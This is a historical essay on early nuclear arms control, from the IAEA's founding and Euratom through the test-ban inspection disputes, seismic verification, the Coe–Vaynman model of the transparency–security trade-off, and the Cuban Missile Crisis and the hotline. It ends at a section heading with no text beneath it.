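Eight countries began drafting the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in early 1955. They were the United States, Britain, France, Canada and four uranium producers: Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them. That autumn 82 states met in New York to settle the final text, which took effect on 29 July 1957.

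The United States wanted safeguards like those it was already writing into its agreements with countries that bought American reactors and fuel. The agency would examine each plant's design, require records and reports, approve reprocessing methods, and send inspectors. If they found a violation, the agency's Board of Governors would report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

| What the United States wanted | Objection | Result |
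|---|---|---|
| Detailed inspection rights in the Statute itself | India wanted to postpone the subject and settle it case by case | The rights stayed, but India added words limiting them to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement" |
| Safeguards on natural uranium as well as enriched material | India and France opposed this | The Statute covers natural uranium |
| Safeguards on new material, such as plutonium, that a reactor makes from supplied fuel | India argued that a country which once took help would never be free of inspection | The Statute covers it |
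| Power to make states deposit surplus plutonium with the agency | India feared that the Board would dominate the states it helped | The power stayed, in a compromise that France and Switzerland devised |

India had grounds to complain of unequal treatment. A country with its own uranium could build reactors without inspection, while a country that imported uranium would face inspection for as long as it used the fuel or anything made from it. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who spoke for India, objected to giving such power to "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Board. Roehrlich writes in *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* that many developing countries warned against "atomic colonialism". She finds that Washington and Moscow at times understood each other strikingly well, while the uranium producers and the countries hoping for assistance often behaved like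 rival blocs. India also had a more specific interest, because it planned to run a reactor called CIRUS on natural uranium, and such reactors produce plutonium.

The Soviet Union accepted strong safeguards in principle in 1955, but by the 1956 conference it was supporting India and trying to limit the agency's responsibilities and budget. Holloway explains in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that Moscow didn't want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy worldwide, and that it saw the agency as a place to compete as well as cooperate. The Soviet Union also secured a requirement that the agency report security matters to the Security Council, where it had the veto that Baruch had tried to exclude from such cases.

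The Americans won most of these arguments on paper, but inspection still covered only what a state received through the agency or chose to submit. Joining the IAEA legally obliged a state only to pay a share of the costs. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the countries already producing fissile material in quantity (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada) would not ask for assistance in the foreseeable future. The three with nuclear weapons would therefore never have to admit an inspector, and their weapons programmes were outside the system from the start. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that assistance it provides or supervises does not serve a military purpose.

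The agency was much weaker than what governments had discussed ten years earlier. The Acheson-Lilienthal authority would have owned the dangerous plants. Even the Soviet Union had proposed, in June 1947, a system of reporting and inspection for national nuclear programmes, including its own and America's. The United States and its allies had rejected that proposal as inadequate.

In a late addition that turned out to be important, Thailand proposed that the agency might also apply safeguards "at the request of a State to any of that State's activities" in atomic energy. Fischer thinks the Americans were obviously behind the proposal. The more cynical delegations called it naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection, and the drafting committee did not bother to write a rule for recovering the cost.

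### An inspectorate with almost nothing to inspect

The new agency had no safeguards system and nothing to safeguard. The reactors and fuel that countries were buying were inspected by the United States or not at all. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. The division's first director, a Canadian physicist, was also its first member of staff.

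Canada and Japan tried to start safeguards with a small Japanese research reactor, for which Canada was in effect donating the uranium. In January 1959 the Board approved safeguards for this one reactor after several days of debate. Agreeing on general rules took another two years, and these covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors. The cautious rules for inspectors, from June 1961, let a government turn down any inspector, prescribe the inspectors' route and send its own officials along. A government was also normally entitled to a week's notice of each visit. Fischer remembers that many governments were shocked at the idea of admitting foreign inspectors at all, and the exemption of the nuclear powers and most of Europe made them more uneasy.

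The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, five years after its founding and nine after Eisenhower's speech. Inspectors checked the design of NORA, a Norwegian research reactor that produced practically no power. That year the agency also agreed to safeguard research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo. The United States invited it to test its procedures at four American reactors. By June 1964 its agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 countries, but no weapons plants.

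### Euratom

In March 1957 six Western European countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) accepted much more oversight when they signed the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. The treaty gives Euratom's inspectors a right of access in almost the same words as the IAEA's statute, because Washington had encouraged both texts. But a country that joins Euratom must open its civil nuclear material to inspection whether or not it has asked for help.

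The inspectors check that material is used as its holder declared, but Article 84 of the treaty exempts material that a member is processing for defence or keeps in a military establishment. So the most demanding inspection system of the decade also left out weapons programmes. In practice, this exemption protected the French programme. Prime Minister Guy Mollet had opposed a French bomb until the humiliation at Suez in November 1956, then pressed ahead with one, which France tested in February 1960.

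Euratom's members had reasons the Soviet Union lacked for accepting inspection. The inspectors would come from a community they were building together, and the United States was offering fuel and help with power stations. But the arrangement hurt the IAEA, because in 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom apply its own safeguards to American supplies. The IAEA's American director general, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower, and the American member of its Board cabled that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Strauss sided with them, arguing that Euratom should not have the right to inspect itself. The State Department and the President thought it more important to bind West Germany into Western Europe.

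As a result, IAEA inspectors stayed out of most of Western Europe until 1978. In Fischer's view, the Soviet Union lost its best reason to support the agency, because it most wanted inspectors to watch West Germany's nuclear industry.

### Did Atoms for Peace spread the bomb?

Critics have argued since the 1960s that the programme spread the means to make nuclear weapons. The British writer Leonard Beaton thought in 1966 that "only a social psychologist" could explain why the nuclear powers believed the programme would make the world safer. The German disarmament physicist Neuneck (2017) says the agency's mandate to promote nuclear energy and prevent its military use was contradictory from the start. American officials had noticed the problem by 1956. A task force estimated that watching one moderate-sized chemical plant would take 40 full-time inspectors, and there were grave doubts that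 effective safeguards were technically possible.

The technology spread faster than inspection did. By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and the Soviet Union was supplying reactors without safeguards, though it required a pledge of peaceful use and the return of spent fuel. In 1955, at a UN conference in Geneva that the United States had proposed, France published the method for recovering plutonium from spent fuel. India is the clearest case against the programme. The plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion came from the CIRUS reactor, which Canada had supplied, along with heavy water from the United States, on promises of peaceful use.

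The next countries to acquire the bomb after Britain mostly did so by other routes. France developed its programme largely on its own. Soviet experts trained Chinese scientists and worked with the engineers designing China's bomb. France gave Israel a reactor and reprocessing technology. John Hall, an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in the 1950s that if the United States withdrew, other suppliers who cared less about military use would take its place. French help to Israel suggests he had a point, but it doesn't show that the United States had to promote the technology as eagerly as it did.

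Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports a further charge that Atoms for Peace gave political cover to the largest nuclear build-up in American history. The speech and the build-up did coincide, but in the same months Dulles was openly threatening massive nuclear retaliation even against conventional attacks, so the government was hardly hiding its reliance on nuclear weapons.

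Defenders of the programme reply, correctly, that it left behind an inspectorate that later treaties could use, though this was partly luck. Thailand's clause became a legal basis for comprehensive safeguards in states without nuclear weapons, and by then the agency had gained practice on small reactors. Nobody in 1956 had planned for that, and the inspectors arrived years after the first reactors. Still, the promotion probably helped to get them admitted, because reactors and fuel were the main thing an outside power could offer a government in return for inspection. Countries that already made their own fissile material did not need the offer.

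## 1954–1962: test-ban talks and the dispute over inspection

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating over inspections on their own soil while the new IAEA was still looking for a reactor to inspect. All three said they wanted to ban nuclear tests. By the spring of 1960, the two large questions left were how long a moratorium on small underground tests should last and how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of an unexplained tremor. The talks still failed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses them as part of its evidence for a mathematical model of the transparency–security trade-off.

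### Fallout, Open Skies and the first underground test

On 28 February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces a military analysis which found that such a bomb could contaminate some 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan.

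In May 1954, Dwight Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He was interested in a moratorium on tests, but he didn't want to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman, Lewis Strauss, believed that testing kept the United States ahead. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

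In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two superpowers would let each other photograph their territory from the air. Coe and Vaynman report that Moscow refused, saying the flights would be used for spying. In 1957 it also turned down an American proposal for a test ban and an end to the production of fissile material, both with inspection. But at UN talks in London the same year it unexpectedly agreed to have monitoring posts on its territory, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The Soviet government was always much more willing to discuss posts, which stay where the host country puts them, than inspection teams, which go to the site of a suspicious event.

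The United States then made a ban harder to police. On 19 September 1957 it fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, in a tunnel in Nevada, and for the first time all the radioactive products of a nuclear explosion stayed underground. The weapons laboratories wanted to avoid fallout and long waits for a favourable wind. But when a test released no debris, other countries had only the tremor as evidence of it.

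### What the experts proposed at Geneva

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick but proposed that scientists first study whether anyone could verify a ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August, with delegations from eight Eastern and Western countries.

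They agreed fairly easily about tests in the air. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* describes how ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would detect a one-kiloton explosion by sampling its fallout 5 to 20 days later. Aircraft could collect fresher samples and determine the time and place of the explosion more exactly.

The need to detect underground tests determined the size of the monitoring network. Yevgeni Federov, the head of the Soviet delegation, wanted 100 to 110 posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of explosions down to one kiloton. The British delegate, Sir William Penney, found a compromise with a higher yield threshold, and the conference adopted it. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* that August described the plan as having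 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships, between 1,000 and more than 3,500 kilometres apart.

The experts thought this network would identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. That left 20 earthquakes a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one, that could be mistaken for bombs. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* noted that each team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles.

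The report did not settle who would work at the posts or who would decide to send a team. The Western scientists wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviet scientists wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. When diplomats took over that autumn, they found staffing nearly as hard to settle as the decision to inspect. In February 1959 the Soviet delegate objected to international staff even at posts in India, Sweden and Mexico, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*.

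### How seismometers tell an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. The fastest seismic waves, called P-waves, carry that push through the earth, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. If even one reliable station records the ground first moving down, the event was an earthquake. In 1958 this was the only method both sides accepted for telling the two apart.

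Reading the direction of the first swing worked badly for small events. A weak P-wave grows gradually out of the background noise, so a seismologist often can't tell whether the first swing was up or down. The American Hardtack II tests of October 1958 suggested that the first swing had to be three times as large as the noise to be readable, where the experts had assumed twice. The size of the signal also depends on the rock around the bomb. An explosion in loose sediment sends out a signal one-seventh as large as the same explosion in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, and one-fourteenth as large as in granite.

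A country determined to cheat could go further and try to muffle its explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated in early 1959 that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would hardly strain the surrounding rock, which could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel that reviewed the idea thought a factor of ten was more likely. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory at Geneva, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. Muffling explosions this way also proved hard. An American project to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton explosion had a year and a budget of $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than its budget and had not started on the cavity.

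In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviets that, based on the Hardtack II data, the agreed network would identify 90% of events only at about 20 kilotons and above, not 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. According to Richards and Zavales, the number for those two countries later turned out to be about zero.

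Part of the error lay in the conversion from the size of a tremor to the size of a bomb. American experts used the formula

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. It puts an explosion of magnitude 4.75 at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock transmits the waves much better. Seismologists could therefore have detected far smaller Soviet tests than Washington supposed.

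The Air Force had also overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, and some in the Air Force had doubts too. But Burr and Montford explain that the work was so classified that the mistake took years to come out. Secrecy had protected Leslie Groves's estimate of Soviet uranium in the same way. In 1962 American officials cut their figure for shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40.

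Some of the new evidence was less reassuring. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton nuclear explosion in a salt formation in New Mexico, about 350 metres underground. The signals were stronger than expected, but seismologists calculated a depth of 130 kilometres, which would have led them to classify the explosion as an earthquake. The true site was also outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched under the rules the Soviet Union was proposing.

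A much better way to tell earthquakes from explosions came just too late. Besides P-waves, both produce slower waves along the earth's surface, and an earthquake's are much stronger than those from an explosion of the same apparent size. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. By the late 1960s, even without the Geneva network, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had thought necessary in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network, if built, would have done about ten times better still.

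### Twenty inspections or three

Formal talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and after a last round of tests the three powers began a moratorium that lasted almost three years. In May 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suggested getting round the veto by agreeing in advance on a small number of inspections a year, so that nobody would need to vote on each one. The dispute then shifted to how many inspections to allow.

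| Date | American position on inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | One after every unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No figure |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 of earlier proposals | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

In private, John Kennedy was willing to consider lowering the American figure further, to six or even five inspections, if the two sides could agree on how an inspection would work. In early 1963, American negotiators thought seven unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory might be enough, while the Soviets offered three.

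An inspection quota lets inspectors visit only some suspicious events, so its value depends on how many there are. In 1962 American officials expected 10 to 15 tremors a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union that instruments could not identify. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would give them a 20 to 30% chance of reaching the site of a single hidden test, and eight visits would give them at least a 53% chance. But a country developing weapons would probably need several tests. If five of 15 unidentified events were tests, three random visits would have about a 74% chance of reaching at least one test site.

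Those figures are optimistic, because inspectors would still have had to find the evidence once they arrived. Smaller explosions would also have been much harder to pick out among the Soviet Union's shallow earthquakes, about 170 of which exceeded magnitude 4.0 each year. Still, for tests of at least magnitude 4.75, the difference between three visits and eight mattered less than one would expect from the long argument over it.

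The best chance of agreement came in 1960. In February the United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold, provided that smaller tests also stopped temporarily. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, were to settle the remaining points at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. The United States had been taking the kind of photographs that Moscow had refused to allow under Open Skies, so the affair gave Khrushchev little reason to admit American inspectors.

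The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, with a series it had obviously prepared for some time. The United States followed two weeks later. By the end of the year Moscow had withdrawn its offer of three inspections and insisted that each side rely on its own instruments.

The same disagreement arose in the talks on general disarmament. In September 1961 John McCloy, who had sat on Dean Acheson's committee in 1946, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on a joint statement of principles. They could not agree on whether inspectors should verify the forces each side kept as well as the weapons it destroyed. The United States thought they had to, since inspectors who watched 100 missiles being destroyed could not tell from that whether 50 or 500 remained. The Soviet Union regarded counting the remaining weapons as espionage.

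### A model of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its good faith by letting the other side inspect. They model when a state would do this. In the model, one state might arm, and the other watches it. In each period they divide something worth 1 in total, and they value each later period somewhat less. In a deal, the first state does not arm, and the second gives it a larger share in return.

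Suppose first that there are no inspectors, so the watching state has only its spies and sensors. A deal is then possible if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next period counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the watching state detects an attempt in that period | To be found |
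| k | Cost of one period's attempt | 0.1 |
| W | What the arming state could expect from a conflict once it has the new weapon | 7 |
| V | What it would get if it were caught and the deal ended | 4 |
| S | What a deal saves the two states together, compared with having none | About 0.53 |

The numbers are invented but consistent with one another. With δ at 0.9, an endless series of periods worth 1 each is worth 10 today, so W and V are shares of 10. If the watching state would tolerate the other's arming rather than fight, a deal saves only what the attempts use up, which is 0.1 a period until one succeeds, or 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), about 0.53, in total.

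The right side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. Success would bring a gain of 7 − 4 = 3. Adjusted for the one-in-ten chance of success and a period's delay, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27, or 0.17 after subtracting the cost of 0.1. The left side is the expected loss. A cheat loses the benefits of the deal if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if it fails and the watching state notices.

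With a 10% chance of detection, the left side is about 0.09, which is less than the temptation, so the state will cheat. At 40% it is about 0.22, and a deal can hold. The two sides are equal at about 29%. A more decisive weapon needs closer monitoring. If W were 8 instead of 7, the required chance of detection would rise to about 50%. For the same reason, a limit of a hundred warheads is easier to police than a limit of zero.

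Inspectors can make the chance of detecting a violation as high as necessary, which lets the inspected state prove it is keeping its word when it otherwise couldn't. But the inspecting state can't credibly promise not to use whatever else its inspectors learn.

In the same example, the inspected state can always expel the inspectors and start to arm. That option is worth about 4.2 to it (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 4, minus about 0.1 for the cost), so any deal must give it at least that much, which leaves at most 5.8 of the 10 for the watching state. If inspection has exposed so much that the watching state could expect 6 from an attack, no division will satisfy both, even if the inspectors are certain to catch every violation. A deal with inspection therefore needs a level of openness high enough to deter cheating and low enough not to invite an attack, and there may be no such level.

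Coe and Vaynman also derive the reverse, that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The result assumes, among other simplifications, that arming takes many periods and that each state acts as a single calculating player. A neutral inspector who reported only "yes" or "no" would nearly meet the condition, but both sides would have to trust that inspector to keep everything else secret.

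The Soviet side of the test-ban talks fits the model quite well. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". According to a secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Moscow's main worry was that access would show the Americans additional targets. The worry had some basis, since Eisenhower valued the posts partly as a way to put "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. But in the spring of 1962 the United States offered to hold most inspections in a part of Siberia that seldom has earthquakes, and Moscow rejected that too. Either it feared what inspectors could see even there, or it had other reasons for refusing besides exposure.

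### Antarctica, the interwar navies and Iraq

In December 1959, during the moratorium, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and it lets each of these countries send observers to any station there at any time. This was far more than Moscow would accept at home. Coe and Vaynman point out that these inspections did not threaten the secrecy of Soviet forces elsewhere, and they take the treaty as a sign that Moscow did not object to inspection as such.

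That inference seems right, but the Antarctic Treaty is an easy test of the model because almost any theory of arms control would have predicted agreement. There was little in Antarctica for inspectors to expose and little to gain by cheating, and no general or weapons laboratory stood to lose much from the ban.

The naval treaties between the world wars are a better test, because the same governments were discussing several kinds of weapon at once. At Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, these governments limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without any inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that "it would not be long" before it heard of one being built. In the model's terms, detection was good enough for a deal without inspectors, as it later was for missile silos because of satellites.

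Aircraft and armies were different because they were dual use. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army fast. Inspection could have dealt with this, and the Allies had made it work in defeated Germany. But Britain did not want inspectors to see how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The governments reached no agreement on land or air forces. The naval treaties collapsed despite good detection, because Japan and Germany abandoned them in the 1930s.

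After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the overlap between the weapons programmes and Saddam Hussein's personal security. He lived in palaces large enough to hide a weapons programme, and the Special Security Office that concealed the programmes also guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Most officials in Washington took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide.

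Iraq is the paper's clearest example of exposure, because the evidence comes from inside the regime. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is much less certain, because it assumes that Washington, which was trying to remove Saddam, would have settled for disarming him. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro also doubt that any inspection could have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the American survey teams who searched the country after the invasion did prove this, at modest cost. But those teams worked in an occupied country, with more access than any government would grant.

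### Opponents at home

An older explanation attributes the failure of arms control mainly to domestic politics, and the test-ban talks offer a good deal of support for it. Strauss and his successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, opposed a complete ban, as did Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Christian Herter, Secretary of State from 1959, would have accepted an "imperfect" system that deterred cheating most of the time, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. A treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales think that by early 1963 a comprehensive ban would have fallen short even if Moscow had agreed to an acceptable number of inspections. On the Soviet side, Khrushchev's military was pressing him to resume testing.

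Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opponents mattered only because of the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting military secrets. Hawks and doves in Washington disagreed about how likely and how serious Soviet cheating would be. If inspection had revealed no military secrets, the two governments could have met the hawks' objections by adopting whatever level of monitoring the most sceptical group demanded.

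Better inspection could answer a senator who really objected to weak verification, but not people who wanted to go on testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that only an energetic test programme could give the United States "superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology". Livermore wanted to develop small tactical weapons. Perfect inspection would have made a ban worse for them, because neither side could then have tested anything.

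Some American demands for inspection may not have been entirely sincere either. At a White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers doubted that the Soviets would ever approve a true agreement and discussed the "propaganda mileage" in negotiating. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse.

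Fear of exposure is probably the best explanation for why the Soviet Union offered so few inspections. Domestic opposition and the seismologists' mistakes better explain why the United States asked for so many and was so slow to lower its number.

The partial ban of 1963 avoided both obstacles because it required no inspectors and let the laboratories keep testing underground. The United States and Britain had proposed a short draft of such a treaty in August 1962, alongside a comprehensive one. The Soviet Union rejected the partial draft because it allowed underground tests, but signed a nearly identical text a year later.

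## 1962–1967: what the Cuban Missile Crisis changed

The Soviet Union refused a partial test ban, then signed nearly the same text a year later. In between, the two superpowers almost went to war. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. John Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October and ordered the US Navy to stop further deliveries. On 28 October Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw similar missiles from Turkey. Two days later Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that they had been "truly on the verge of war", according to minutes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

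Agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, but none of those between the superpowers gave anyone a right to inspect, and several other things had also changed by the summer of 1963. People who expect an AI disaster to lead governments to negotiate often have this sequence of crisis and agreement in mind.

### What the leaders did not know

Messages between Moscow and Washington moved slowly during the crisis. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took almost twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and a second letter with a harder demand arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect his coded telegrams. On 28 October Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

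On 27 October, Soviet air-defence officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without asking Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States would bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held off.

That night the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, had to surface among American warships to recharge its batteries. In his only known public account, given in 1997, Vasily Arkhipov, its brigade's chief of staff, said that American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the officers with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could have taken this for an attack, dived and considered himself at war. Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear weapon or his own role. Other submariners say that Savitsky did order a dive and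 call for the nuclear torpedo, and that Arkhipov saw the Americans were only signalling and calmed him down. The National Security Archive (2022), which published Arkhipov's account in English, accepts this version but notes that none of these witnesses saw the exchange on the tower.

Washington also did not know that Cuba held 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use against an invasion force or the American base at Guantánamo. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. The local commanders could physically fire them, but whether they had permission is disputed. The defence minister never signed the draft order granting it, although a Soviet general who had helped plan the operation said that they had received it orally. On 27 October Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its orders, which suggests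 it was worried that the commanders might act on their own.

These last two facts can explain little of what happened in 1963, although they are now the most frightening parts of the story. The submarine commanders left the incident on B-59 out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962 and tried to suppress it for almost 40 years. American officials learned of the tactical warheads only in 1992. Kennedy was therefore reacting to a smaller danger than he had faced. Khrushchev knew about the warheads, though apparently not about the submarine.

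The Soviet withdrawal was an early test of verification. Khrushchev had accepted United Nations inspections on Cuban soil, but Fidel Castro refused to allow them. The United States instead used ships and aircraft to count 42 missiles on the decks of departing freighters, whose crews pulled back the covers. This method worked well for missiles but missed the tactical warheads, which left on 1 December aboard a cargo ship whose load American intelligence did not identify. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, had told Castro in November that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads.

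### The hotline

The first agreement after the crisis addressed how slowly the two governments had exchanged messages during it. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet delegates in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up a direct link, which opened at the end of August. The link used a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone so that each side could read and translate an exact text. PNND, a network of parliamentarians for nuclear disarmament, says that drafts for such a link had existed since 1954 and that the crisis finally led the governments to agree on one.

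The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (FAS, 1963) requires each government to keep the communications link working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. It does not require either government to send or answer messages, and it does not limit weapons. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped for wider agreements.

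The Washington–Moscow hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Such steps are usually voluntary, but the duty to maintain the hotline's equipment was formal. War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on security policy, reports that Washington used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and describes the US–China channel for AI incidents as the same kind of measure.

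The clearest effect of the crisis was the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both governments had experienced how slowly their messages travelled during the crisis, the hotline was cheap, and installing a teleprinter in Moscow did not give the Americans any information about Soviet missiles.

### Why the comprehensive ban still failed

Khrushchev made a larger concession first. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, after refusing any for a year. He said he was agreeing to an American offer. The Soviets claimed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in a conversation with a Soviet deputy foreign minister that autumn. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department guide to the American records, Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only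 two had to be in areas without earthquakes. The "two" may have caused the confusion. No American record of the conversation exists, though Dean's aide supported his version.

Talks in New York in January 1963 produced no agreement. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" to the three annual inspections he had offered. By April the two sides' numbers were still quite close. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month in Papers Past, said that the United States and Britain had offered to spread about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. If the number had been the main obstacle, negotiators should have been able to bridge a gap of one or two inspections a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three.

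The LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), an American official history, attributes the failure to ban underground tests to the old disagreement about whether instruments alone could police such a ban. That was the formal dispute, but Khrushchev himself was worried about his missiles. In July 1962 the departing American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, cabled that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles" (Office of the Historian, *200. Editorial Note*).

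The crisis gave Khrushchev little reason to relax. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and it had just lost the ones in Cuba meant to make up for this. That autumn the KGB had also caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had told the Americans and the British a great deal about the country's strategic position.

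Coe and Vaynman's model of the transparency–security trade-off helps to separate the two effects of the crisis. In the earlier example, an agreement with inspection left the watching state at most 5.8 out of a total of 10, so no agreement was possible if it could expect 6 from attacking a state it had inspected. If the watching state comes to see war as more destructive, it will expect less than 6 from attacking, and inspection becomes safer for the other side. A scare should therefore help, but only if the weaker state believes that its rival has lost interest in attacking. In early 1963, however, Khrushchev was dealing with a government that had just used its military advantage to make him back down. Coe and Vaynman also show in their mathematical appendix that a state may keep inspectors out simply to protect its position in a war, even when everyone already knows it is arming, so a refusal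 is poor evidence that it intends to cheat.

Even if Khrushchev had accepted four inspections a year, Kennedy would probably have lacked the votes in the Senate.

### Moscow, July 1963

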